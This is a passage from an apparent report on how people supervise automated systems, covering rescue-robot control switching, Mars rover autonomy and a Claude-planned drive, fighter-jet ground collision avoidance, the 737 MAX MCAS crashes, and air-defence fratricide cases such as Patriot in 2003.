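The runs in the first column always came first, so practice may explain much of the large improvement seen with the controller. Comparing the other two columns is fairer because the researchers varied the order of those runs. Sharing the decision saved 18 seconds compared with leaving it to the controller. The differences in collisions were too small to support a conclusion.

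When either the participant or the controller could switch, the controller started only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches. When only the controller could switch, it did so about three times, and those runs were only slightly slower, which suggests that people made many switches they didn't need. Participants who switched often in 2016 did so again in the new runs. Chiou and colleagues think this may reflect personality or preference more than the state of the robot.

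### Conflicts over control

The second test used a real robot in a university building in Birmingham, England. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, searched a corridor and offices for victims and hazard signs. A toy meerkat represented a living victim and a teddy bear a dead one. After searching each area, the operator had to mark on a floor plan what they had seen, so the robot was often left unattended. A box narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces disrupted the laser readings, and one office had a weak wireless signal that delayed both pictures and commands.

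Each person did the search three times, in varying order.

| Average per run | Teleoperation only | Operator switches | Either switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 366.3 s | 327.9 s | 349.5 s |
| Collisions | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Workload, as rated by the operator | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Switches of control | None | 9.1 | 15.1 |

People with the button finished 38 seconds sooner than those who had to steer all the way, a statistically significant difference. With the controller added, the average time was between the other two and did not differ significantly from either.

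The controller often interrupted people who knew what they were doing. If an operator drove closer to a sign to read it, or edged through the narrow doorway, the robot stopped making progress towards its stated goal and the controller took over. The operator then took control back. Of the 15.1 switches, the controller started 3.4 and the operator 11.7. The operators' 11.7 was 2.6 more than when they alone could switch, about what we would expect if they reversed most of the controller's switches.

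Runs with more switches by the controller also took longer. Either the conflicts wasted time or weaker operators needed more help, and 12 people are too few to tell which. Several participants called the controller intrusive, though they said it had helped at times.

These are false interventions with the roles reversed: a machine overrules a person who was right. Chiou and colleagues suggest predicting what the operator is trying to do, or letting either side refuse a handover. A simpler rule might work nearly as well. The controller could take over only after the joystick had been still for several seconds, since the operator was moving it in both of their examples. This would still rescue a robot whose operator was busy with the floor plan. It wouldn't help when an exhausted operator kept steering badly, but then the controller can't reliably determine that its own plan is better.

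Neither experiment cut the connection. The controller's most valuable use may be to take over when the operator disappears, and it remains untested there.

### One supervisor underground

Robots went out of contact with their operators in the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, which the Pentagon's research agency ran in September 2021. Teams had an hour to search a course of tunnels, caves and mock city spaces in Kentucky for 40 objects, such as backpacks, phones and heated dummies that represented survivors. Only one person on each team could direct the robots or see their data.

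One person can't steer several robots at once, and radio didn't reach most of the course. The robots therefore explored by themselves, built maps and dropped small radio relays. A robot that lost contact could keep exploring and deliver its findings once back in range. The supervisor's job was to send robots to neglected areas and check possible finds before reporting them, much as a crew chief checks pictures of parcels.

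The two best teams, CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61, each scored 23 of the 40 objects, and CERBERUS won on a tie-break. That is impressive for one supervisor with a team of robots, but even the best entries missed 17 objects in an hour. A rescue team could use such robots to decide where to look first, but couldn't rely on them to declare a building empty.

### The delay to Mars

Disaster robots lose contact unpredictably, whereas the communication delay between Earth and Mars is known in advance. Nobody can shorten it, because it depends on the speed of light and the positions of the planets. *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs NASA's Mars rovers, gives the average distance as 225 million kilometres. The distance varies from about 55 to 401 million kilometres.

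Suppose a rover meets an obstacle every ten metres and must ask Earth for help each time, and an operator takes five minutes to choose a way round. The drive is otherwise like Perseverance's longest, which covered 411.7 metres in 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025).

| | Planets closest | Average distance | Planets farthest apart |
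|---|---|---|---|
| Latency, one way | 3.1 min | 12.5 min | 22.3 min |
| Question and answer | 6.1 min | 25.0 min | 44.6 min |
| Distance driven in the same time | 151 m | 73 m | 47 m |

Even these distances are overestimates, because they assume continuous contact, whereas a rover exchanges most of its data through spacecraft that pass overhead a few times a day. If a rover's software can't find a safe path, the rover stops, and according to *Proposing new path-planning metrics for operating rovers on Mars*, operators see the fault the following day. At one obstacle a day, the rover would advance ten metres a day, and the nearly 32 kilometres that Perseverance had driven in its obstacle-avoiding mode by December 2025 would have taken almost nine years.

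A veto would also fail at most distances between Earth and Mars. The rover can scan for obstacles up to 50 feet (15 metres) ahead, according to Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously*. At its usual speed of about 93 metres an hour, it covers that distance in ten minutes. If an operator saw the obstacle in a live picture and immediately sent a stop command, it would arrive in time only when the planets were fairly close.

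### The daily plan

Operators give a Mars rover its instructions for the day in one batch. *Distributed Cognition and the Experience of Presence* describes the routine on the Spirit and Opportunity mission. Scientists chose what to examine, and engineers known as rover planners turned the requests into exact movements. The planners tested the commands in a simulator before sending them, and learned many hours later what had happened.

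Perseverance's planners still work in much this way. They study the latest pictures and the rover's reported condition, then mark a route with waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. They can also mark keep-out zones, which the rover must avoid even if its cameras detect no hazard there. The rover carries out the plan and sends back data, which the team reviews before writing the next plan. The team approves a whole day's work at once, with a much longer gap between approval and action than a surgeon would accept.

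*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 60 engineers control and maintain the driving, arm and sampling equipment of one rover. Waymo, by comparison, had one remote agent on duty for every 43 cars. But nobody can tow a stuck rover, and the mission cost about $2.7 billion. If the team costs $70,000 a day, which is a guess, it only has to lower the daily chance of losing the rover by 1 in 39,000 to pay for itself.

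The rover also depends on the team more than its driving record suggests. When wildfires near JPL closed the laboratory in January 2025, the mission suspended operations for twelve days. The pause delayed the mission but did no reported harm, because the rover can safely stand still on Mars.

When the engineers review plans in advance, they distinguish between those that might stop the rover and those that might damage it. In March 2025 the scientists wanted to grind a patch on a rock too uneven to meet the team's guidelines for placing the drill. The team accepted the risk, but the drill slipped and the rover halted by itself. In July the team tried a rock so small that it was likely to turn under the drill. The engineers discussed whether this could harm the hardware and decided that it could only cause a halt. The rock did move, but the drill had already exposed enough of it to study.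 Recovering from a halt can take a day or more, which is sometimes worth it for an interesting rock, but the same reasoning would never justify a plan that might break the arm.

### How Perseverance finds its way

Between waypoints, the rover uses a system called AutoNav. Two cameras photograph the ground ahead from slightly different positions, and the software uses the differences between the pictures to calculate the distance to each rock. It builds a height map from these distances, compares possible paths across it, and picks one that avoids steep or rough ground and the planners' keep-out zones. It repeats this as the rover moves.

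The rover also measures how far it has moved by comparing successive pictures of the ground, a method called visual odometry, because its wheels can turn in loose sand without moving it. If the wheels slip more than the planners allow, the rover stops.

Perseverance does these calculations while its wheels are turning. It has a second computer with a processor that speeds up the image analysis. JPL's *NASA's Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel* gave the rover's possible top speed as 120 metres an hour, compared with about 20 for its predecessor, Curiosity, which has an earlier version of AutoNav.

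Perseverance's crossing of Snowdrift Peak, a boulder field about half a kilometre wide, showed the value of letting a rover steer itself. The planners drew a straight route of 520 metres through the field. Universe Today's *NASA's Perseverance Rover is Setting Records on Mars* reports that the rover drove 759 metres, largely because it had to go round hazards that satellite pictures didn't show. Planners on Earth could not have drawn that route in advance. The rover still crossed the field in about a third of the time that other NASA rovers would have needed, according to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*.

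AutoNav works only within operating limits that people set. At landing, its tilt limit was 16 degrees, based on how badly a test rover on Earth had coped with pure sand. That limit was no problem on the crater floor, but in spring 2024 the rover reached ground so steep and rocky that it couldn't use AutoNav for two months. The team ran simulations to check that higher limits would be acceptable, then raised them and changed some of the software. Testing was delayed because the rover's twin on Earth had lost some of its wheel motors to another experiment, so the team kept several of the new features switched off on Mars until engineers could test them.

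### How much of the driving is autonomous?

*Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reported that AutoNav evaluated 88% of the 17.7 kilometres Perseverance drove in its first Martian year. The previous record for distance evaluated autonomously was 2.4 kilometres, set by Opportunity over its whole life. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) put Curiosity's autonomous share at about 6.2%.

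By 11 December 2025 the team had commanded 42.3 kilometres of driving, and Maimone and colleagues describe over 90% of it as autonomous. In their breakdown, however, the rover drove only 75% of the distance in the mode that lets it steer round obstacles, and 23% in a mode that follows the path sent from Earth whatever the cameras show. The over-90% figure presumably includes stretches where the software assessed the ground without choosing the path. The 75% figure is therefore a better measure of how often the rover replaced a human decision, and it is still about 12 times Curiosity's share.

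The gain in speed is easier to measure. Perseverance overtook Curiosity's total distance in May 2025, on its 1,519th Martian day, when Curiosity had been driving for 4,554. Software explains only part of this, because mission managers also allowed long drives between sampling sites. The longest one-day drive before Perseverance was Opportunity's 219 metres in 2005, and Perseverance had beaten that on 37 days by August 2025.

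The need for human review still limited how far the rover could drive, because small errors in its estimated position add up. Its longest drive without a review was 699.9 metres over three days. After a long drive, the rover might be several metres from where its map puts it, and keep-out zones marked on the map would then be in the wrong place to protect it. Planners used to correct the position by matching the rover's pictures with images from orbit. Since February 2026 the rover has been able to do this itself.

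It does so on a fast commercial processor whose memory is failing, so the software repeats the calculation until two results agree, normally to within ten centimetres. On the first full run on 2 February, one attempt failed and the next two matched. Repeating the calculation is an easy substitute for having a person check for memory errors. But if the matching method mistook one group of rocks for another, both runs would probably make the same mistake and agree.

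### Choosing rocks without asking

A rover that stops somewhere new can either wait until people have seen the place or choose its own target to examine. Curiosity pioneered the second option with software called AEGIS, as *Towards Camera-LIDAR Fusion-Based Terrain Modelling for Planetary Surfaces* notes. AEGIS finds rocks in a picture, ranks them by features scientists have specified, such as brightness and size, and aims a laser instrument at the highest-ranked one.

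Francis and colleagues reported in *Science Robotics* in 2017 that AEGIS hit the kind of rock the scientists wanted 93% of the time over 2.5 kilometres of unfamiliar ground. They estimated that aiming without looking would have succeeded 24% of the time.

A 7% error rate is tolerable when a rover chooses its own laser targets, though it would be far too high for cutting a bile duct. A mistake wastes a few laser pulses on uninteresting soil, and the scientists can choose another target in the morning. Asking for their approval first would delay the work by a day and prevent almost no harm. The scientists supervise the choice only by specifying which features the rover should look for and by reviewing the results. But people still select the rocks that Perseverance drills, because it has a limited number of sample tubes.

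### A route planned by a language model

In December 2025, JPL tested whether AI could also take over part of the planning done on Earth. On two days, engineers had Anthropic's generative AI model Claude choose the waypoints that rover planners normally choose.

Working from satellite pictures and slope data, the model identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then drew a continuous path between them. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the model built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The engineers had first given it material from their years of driving experience.

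To check the result, the engineers ran the commands through a simulation of the rover, which covered more than 500,000 variables and predicted its position and any hazards along the route. They also compared the path with pictures taken from the ground, which the model hadn't been given. These showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the engineers made what Anthropic calls minor changes to the route there.

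Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. AutoNav can steer around obstacles between waypoints, so the model didn't have to get every metre of the route right.

These results are weak evidence of how the model would do unchecked. Two successes out of two are compatible with a true success rate as low as 22%, at 95% confidence, and both came after the engineers had corrected the route. A more useful test would have the model plan routes for many of the past drives in JPL's years of records, then compare its waypoints with the planners' choices and with what the rover found.

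Neither JPL nor Anthropic states how long the checks took. The checks probably added little delay, because the team runs the same simulation every day on plans written by people, and the rover has to wait for its next instructions anyway. Anthropic reports that the engineers expect the model to halve the time needed to plan a route, but this is a forecast, and the company benefits from the claim. If the forecast is right, the main saving will be in labour. The time saved will help the rover drive farther only if the team can use it to plan drives it would otherwise have skipped.

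The saving would also disappear if people had to repeat the model's work to check it. Looking at the ground pictures was worthwhile because they contained information the model lacked. A planner who only rechecked the same satellite pictures might well miss what the model had missed.

### Errors between the plan and the review

People supervise a Mars drive before it starts and after it ends. During the drive, the rover relies only on its own checks, and some errors get past the people, the simulation and the software.

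The most dangerous of these hazards is loose ground that looks firm. In autumn 2024 Perseverance began to climb a slope called Summerland Trail. The planners expected an easy drive because the slope was moderate and the surface looked like ground that both rovers had crossed before. The surface was much looser than that, and drive after drive stopped when the wheels slipped past a set limit. The rover reached the top only after the planners sent it sideways and backwards to rockier ground. Checking the plan again would not have helped, because the planners had judged the sand by its appearance in satellite pictures and the rover's own images. The rover detected the problem by measuring how much its wheels slipped as it drove.

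Such a limit works only if the rover can still get out when it stops. In 2009 the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap and never left it.

The rover's own checks can also fail many times in one place. Visual odometry had worked in 99.83% of attempts by December 2025, but 42% of its failures happened on one 75-metre stretch, where the ground was so featureless that the software had nothing to track. The first two drives there stopped early. For the third, the planners switched off the usual response to such failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They knew that the ground was firm and that the rover was designed to free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving. This was a sensible use of advance supervision, but if they had been wrong about the ground, nobody could have intervened before the rover dug itself in.

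Some errors come from the supervisors. Engineers changed the motor settings to stop the brakes from closing too abruptly, and the steering motors then began to report faults on easy ground. The new settings had made the software stop monitoring the motors too soon after they were released. A review after the drives revealed the cause, and a longer monitoring time fixed the problem. These faults only interrupted the work, but a mistake in the settings affects every drive until somebody notices it.

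Reviewing a drive afterwards works least well when nothing goes wrong. A rover that passes an unusual rock at noon reports a successful drive, and the rock may take up only a few pixels in one of hundreds of pictures. If a scientist spots it the next morning, the rover may already be 300 metres away, and driving back would take most of another day.

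## Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

A fighter pilot is on board and can react sooner than a Mars rover's distant supervisors, but may pass out in a hard turn and typically needs 20 or 30 seconds to recover. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness while turning at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity), and the turn became a dive. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021).

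His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him over the radio three times to recover. At about the third call, the jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, ending the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The instructor first called when the student was at 12,500 feet, roughly four seconds before the system acted. With a button to recover the student's jet, he could have acted in time. But most pilots have nobody watching them so closely, and the student would not have answered a request for approval from the system.

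### How the system times its escape

The F-16 version has one escape manoeuvre and decides only when to use it.

1. GPS and other sensors supply the jet's position, speed and attitude.
2. The software predicts the path the jet would follow if the escape began now.
3. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer.
4. When the path touches the buffer, an autopilot rolls the jet upright and pulls up at 5 g, or less at low speed.
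5. Once the jet is clear of the terrain, the pilot has control again.

Because the software checks the escape path, a jet can point straight at a mountain for some time without triggering a recovery. Hobbs and colleagues explain the idea with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit the wall yet but can no longer avoid hitting it. Auto GCAS has to act before the jet reaches the equivalent point.

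A simplified calculation shows how low a diving jet can be when it begins its escape. Suppose the jet dives at 45 degrees and 600 feet a second, or about 410 miles an hour. It loses 424 feet of height during a one-second roll. In a 5-g pull-up, one g offsets the jet's weight and the other four bend its path into a curve with a radius of about speed² / (4 × gravity), here 2,800 feet. In that curve the jet loses height equal to the radius × (1 − the cosine of the dive angle), or about 820 feet. Without a safety buffer, it must therefore begin its escape at least 1,240 feet above the ground.

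### Why warnings were not enough

The Air Force and Navy tried warnings first. F-16s received a predictive warning system in the 1990s, and the Navy's F/A-18s received another in the early 2000s. *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015), an Air Force dissertation, cites a 2006 Pentagon business case which found that the rate at which American fighter pilots flew sound aircraft into the ground had shown no statistically significant change in 40 years, despite better training and the new warnings. Such crashes are rare enough that the analysis could have missed a modest improvement, but the warnings clearly hadn't solved the problem.

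A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, and it must leave a disoriented one enough time to respond. In the 45-degree dive, a warning that leaves five seconds to respond must sound at 3,360 feet. A pilot who dives at a practice target and plans to pull up at 2,000 feet would hear it on every pass and soon learn to ignore it. A later warning would give a disoriented pilot too little time.

F-16 pilots could also press a button to make the autopilot recover the aircraft. This helps pilots who realise they are disoriented, but many don't. The automatic recovery also doesn't take the terrain into account.

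Auto GCAS avoids the conflict over timing because it doesn't have to leave time for a person to respond. Suplisson describes the flight tests, held between January and October 1997, in which engineers set how early the system may act. Test pilots dived towards the ground and used the recovery button, going lower on each run as long as they felt comfortable, then rated their anxiety. Pilots regarded a recovery as a nuisance if it came more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it would work, so the system may act only within those 1.5 seconds.

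In the example, that is at about 1,880 feet, just below the height at which the alert pilot meant to pull up. Waiting gives alert pilots time to pull up on their own, which helps distinguish them from pilots in trouble. Suppose one pilot passes out in 100,000 practice dives, and 5,000 alert pilots haven't begun to pull up five seconds before the last moment. Triggering a recovery then would interrupt all 5,000 to save one. If only two alert pilots are still diving when 1.5 seconds remain, waiting until then cuts the false interventions from 5,000 to two.

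### Do no harm, do not interfere, avoid collisions

The designers ranked their aims in that order, so preventing a crash comes last. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's introduction to its open-source software for civil aircraft, explains that a system with these priorities does nothing unless acting is certain to improve safety.

"Do no harm" largely concerns faults. If the navigation system wrongly indicated that the jet was upside down, the autopilot could roll the jet over and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks that its components are responding and that their readings are plausible, and doesn't start a recovery if a subsystem it needs has failed. It also stays inactive during aerial refuelling, when a sudden climb could hit the tanker, and when the jet is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre.

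Under the "do not interfere" requirement, the system activates late and stays inactive during landing. Pilots can choose a smaller safety buffer for low flying, which gives them less protection, or switch the system off. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot interviewed during development thought that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off. A system that can prevent 98% of ground collisions prevents only 49% if half the pilots turn it off, so ranking collision prevention last among the requirements probably saves more lives than ranking it first.

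### Tests, saves and gaps

The recovery worked reliably in testing. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter fleet, reports that 103 test flights had produced 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures by autumn 2010. If the recoveries were independent, the failure rate could still be as high as about one in 550, at 95% confidence. But recoveries that testers provoke by diving at the ground can't show how often the system would interrupt a normal flight.

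Lockheed Martin, which helped develop Auto GCAS and sells it, claims that the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page, gives totals of 12 pilots and 11 F-16s, counting from September 2014.

Counting saves takes judgement, because nobody knows for certain what the pilot would have done. The Air Force Safety Center credits the F-22's system with three more saves, according to EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’*, but Lockheed Martin accepts only one. In one disputed case in 2016, a disoriented pilot heard the warning at 1,540 feet over the sea and recovered by himself.

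The claimed total of F-16 saves is plausible given past crashes. From 2000 to 2013, by Suplisson's figures, the American armed forces lost 14 pilots and 17 F-16s in accidents that Auto GCAS could have prevented, or one pilot a year. Thirteen saves in 12 years is about the same rate. The 2006 business case had forecast that the system would save 11 pilots and 17 F-16s between 2011 and 2025. These comparisons are rough, because the fleet and its flying hours changed and the saves include at least one foreign trainee. The totals of saves leave out needless recoveries, so they don't measure how often the system interferes with a pilot.

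The F-16 had no ground collisions in the eight years after it received Auto GCAS, according to the FAA VAIL Project, which gives no accident records to support this. Only about two-thirds of the Air Force's F-16s had the system when the Safety Center disclosed the F-22 cases. Japan lost an F-35 and its pilot at sea in April 2019, probably because the pilot became disoriented. The F-35 did not yet have the system.

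A jet with Auto GCAS can still crash during landing, after an engine failure or by hitting another aircraft. DVIDS's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), a US military release, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths but only 26% of aircraft losses to ground collisions. Presumably many pilots eject in other accidents, while a pilot who doesn't know the ground is close has no reason to.

Waiting for better evidence also left pilots without the system for longer. Tests began in 1984, and by November 1998 a joint programme with Sweden had shown that the system worked well on fighters, but then the money ran out. Work resumed in 2007, after the defense secretary had ordered a large cut in accidents, and the new programme cost about $26 million. The F-16s with digital flight controls had the system by the end of 2014.

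In 2001, Major Aaron George, a test pilot, and the photographer Judson Brohmer flew into the ground in a jet without an automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). The commander of George's squadron later said the system could have saved them, according to Air Force Reserve Command. The US Navy is only now preparing to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornet fighters and Growler electronic-warfare jets, Aviation Week reports in *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

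### The supervision that remains

In Auto GCAS, a machine supervises a person, which reverses the usual roles. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a paper on tests with an experimental F-16, describes many collision avoidance systems as supervisors that leave the pilot alone until safety is at risk. The pilot can veto a recovery at any time. An unconscious pilot can't use the veto but mostly doesn't need it, because it is meant for alert pilots whose jets pull up unnecessarily.

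People exercise most of their control before and after the flight. Engineers choose the buffers, the escape manoeuvre and the conditions that block it. The system records data on every activation, so investigators can check whether the recovery was necessary and began at the right time. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the squadron that tested Auto GCAS before its introduction was still testing fixes a few years later for problems found in service.

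People also have to repeat this work for each type of aircraft rather than simply copy the F-16's 1.5 seconds. A tanker or airliner climbs too poorly to pull up over a mountain at the last moment, and may have to turn away instead. Suplisson notes that nobody had yet established at what point crews of heavy military aircraft would consider a recovery a nuisance.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In September 2018, a test pilot predicted that automatic ground collision avoidance would soon reach airliners, but Boeing and Airbus said they had no near-term plans for it (Aviation Today, 2018). Five weeks later, a different automatic system contributed to the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a new Boeing 737 MAX, which killed all 189 people on board. In March 2019, the same system contributed to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which killed 157.

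The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was meant to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. If the wings met the air at too steep an angle while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. On the Lion Air flight, one angle sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the pilots kept countering it until they lost control.

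When time is short, a system can be justified in acting without approval, but only if its own errors are rare, limited and easy to stop, none of which was true of MCAS's errors.

| | Auto GCAS on the F-16 | MCAS before its redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor checks | Doesn't act if a system it depends on has failed | Used one of two angle sensors without comparing them |
| Limit on authority | One roll and pull-up, until the jet is clear | Up to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement each time, with no separate limit on the total |
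| Repeated activation | Only if the jet needs another escape | Five seconds after the pilots stopped correcting it, while the reading stayed high |
| Override | Pilot can interrupt it or switch it off | Switches on the control wheel paused it; two others cut the power to the stabiliser motor |
| Assumed pilot response | None | About four seconds |

Auto GCAS's 5-g pull-up is far more violent than anything MCAS did, but a needless pull-up is less dangerous because it usually takes the jet away from the ground. The designers also blocked the manoeuvre in the situations where climbing would be most dangerous. MCAS pushed the nose down, often at low altitude, and a single false reading could trigger it repeatedly. The Lion Air crew corrected it several times in a row, but it kept activating.

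Boeing relied on pilots to catch MCAS errors. An internal document that the US House transportation committee published in 2020 said pilots typically reacted in about four seconds, and warned that a reaction slower than ten seconds could be catastrophic. The NTSB noted in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS errors had left out the other alerts that a faulty angle sensor would set off. In both crashes, the control column shook to warn of a stall and the two pilots' instruments showed different readings. The Lion Air crew's manuals didn't explain MCAS, so the pilots had to diagnose a system they didn't know about while struggling to control the jet.

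The override was also harder to use than it looked. After the first crash, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, told pilots to use the two cutout switches. The Ethiopian crew did so, but cutting the power left them with only a hand wheel to move the stabiliser, and they couldn't turn it at such high speed. The flight data suggest they switched the power back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and the jet crashed soon afterwards.

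Indonesian investigators found that another crew had survived the same fault in the Lion Air jet the night before it crashed. That crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, used the cutout switches and flew on to Jakarta. Their written report didn't mention the shaking column or the switches, and the jet took off again the next morning. If someone had routinely reviewed a record of each MCAS activation before the next flight, the jet might have stayed on the ground.

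That flight also shows that MCAS had much less reason than Auto GCAS to override the pilots. An F-16 diving at the ground will crash if the system does nothing, but the 737 flew safely for over an hour without MCAS. The redesign that the FAA approved in November 2020 compares both angle sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they disagree too much. It also allows only one activation each time the angle becomes too steep, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling on the control column.

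## Air and missile defence

A needless pull-up by a fighter jet rarely hurts anyone, but an air defence crew has no safe fallback. Firing needlessly may kill the people in a friendly jet or an airliner, and waiting too long may let an incoming missile kill the people the crew is there to protect.

### From detection to firing

Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot are American systems with very different ranges. Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun, a warship's last defence against missiles. Aegis connects a warship's radar to interceptors that can hit targets much farther away. Patriot is a land-based missile battery that protects places such as airfields and cities.

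All three follow roughly the same steps. The radar detects an object, and after several readings the software estimates its position, speed and direction. This estimate is called a track, and the software compares it with the behaviour of known threats. Patriot and Aegis can also send a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. A missing answer is only weak evidence that the aircraft is hostile, because the transponder may be broken or set to different codes. If the object still appears hostile, the system ranks it by urgency, assigns a weapon, fires and checks whether the target is gone.

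In a mode that requires approval, the system prepares the shot and an operator authorises it. In an automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets conditions set by the crew, and the operator can only veto the shot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how Aegis crews write such conditions in advance. A captain could let the ship fire automatically at fast, low-flying objects from one direction and require approval for everything else.

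Phalanx depends most on its automatic mode. Its shells are effective to roughly 1.5 kilometres, and a missile at 700 metres a second covers that distance in about two seconds.

### A 29-second time budget

A missile at that speed, about twice the speed of sound, covers 20 kilometres in 29 seconds. If it flies just above the waves, the horizon may hide it from a ship's radar until it is not much farther away than that. Suppose the defenders want to hit the missile at least 3 kilometres away and their interceptor averages 1,000 metres a second. The times for the other steps below are invented.

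| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Missile flies from 20 km to 3 km | 24.3 |
| Less the interceptor's flight | 3.0 |
| Less tracking | 4.0 |
| Less identification | 3.0 |
| Less launching | 1.0 |
| Left for a person's decision | 13.3 |

Thirteen seconds may be enough for a trained operator who is already watching the screen to approve a launch. But interceptors can miss, and the crew wants time to fire again. If spotting a miss and launching a second interceptor takes two seconds, the operator has only 4.8 seconds to approve the first launch.

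If each interceptor hits 80% of the time, independently of the others, one shot lets through 20% of missiles and two shots let through 4%. An operator who takes ten seconds to approve the launch has time for only one shot, which makes a hit on the ship five times as likely. The crew could fire two interceptors together, but it would then run out of interceptors sooner in a long attack.

Whether approval is worth the lost shot depends on what else might be in the air. Suppose a missile that gets through kills 20 people. Waiting for approval then causes an average of 3.2 extra deaths whenever the target really is a missile. Suppose also that the operator catches half of the cases in which the target is actually a friendly aircraft. If the only aircraft nearby are two-seat jets, approval saves lives on balance only when the chance that the target is one of them is above 76%. If the target could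 be an airliner with 290 people on board, a chance of just over 2% is enough.

An airliner can't fly at 700 metres a second, so a rule that limits automatic fire to objects much faster than airliners prevents the system from shooting one down by mistake. The rule uses none of the 29 seconds that a missile at that speed takes to cover 20 kilometres. Missiles that fly at an airliner's speed are easier to confuse with one, but at 250 metres a second they take 80 seconds to cover the same distance, which leaves more time to check.

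Earlier detection helps too. If a radar aircraft detected the fast missile at 100 kilometres, the defenders would gain another 114 seconds.

### Many attackers at once

If eight of these missiles arrive together, an operator who judges them one by one has an average of 1.7 seconds for each, even with no time reserved for second shots. Slow attackers can cause the same problem in large numbers. A propeller drone flying at 50 metres a second takes 400 seconds to cover 20 kilometres, which is long enough to consult headquarters, but if 100 drones arrive together, the operator has an average of four seconds for each.

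Extra operators help only if they can divide the tracks among themselves without missing one or firing twice at another. The crew can also approve firing on a whole group of tracks with one decision, such as everything approaching from one direction below a certain height, but a friendly aircraft that strays into the group then gets no separate check. An attacker can exploit both limits by sending cheap decoys ahead of the real missiles.

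### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen. On 23 March, a US battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams.

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that Patriot had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The crew believed a missile was coming straight at them and fired in self-defence.

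Identification friend or foe (IFF) failed in both modes the battery could use. The battery had not loaded the codes for one, and the Tornado didn't answer in the other, probably because of a fault its crew couldn't see. The battery's full communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew couldn't easily check their radar picture against other units'. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and had not covered false alarms enough.

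The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board thought if they had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

On 2 April, another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot, Nathan White. According to Scharre, crews had been keeping their launchers on standby after the Tornado's loss so that Patriot couldn't fire by itself. An officer ordered the launchers made ready for a possible shot, but the system was still in automatic mode and fired at once, without a separate order to fire.

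In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that identification friend or foe (IFF) had worked poorly and that the units needed better links to one another. It also criticised the largely automatic way of operating and recommended giving operators more control. Automatic operation suits a heavy missile attack, but Iraq's attacks were light, and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

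When aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, a rare mistake can make up a large share of the firings. Two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but by these counts Patriots fired on only 11 targets, and two of them were friendly. A classifier that is wrong about one aircraft in 20,000 may therefore still need a supervisor.

### USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The captain ordered two missiles fired, which killed all 290 people on board.

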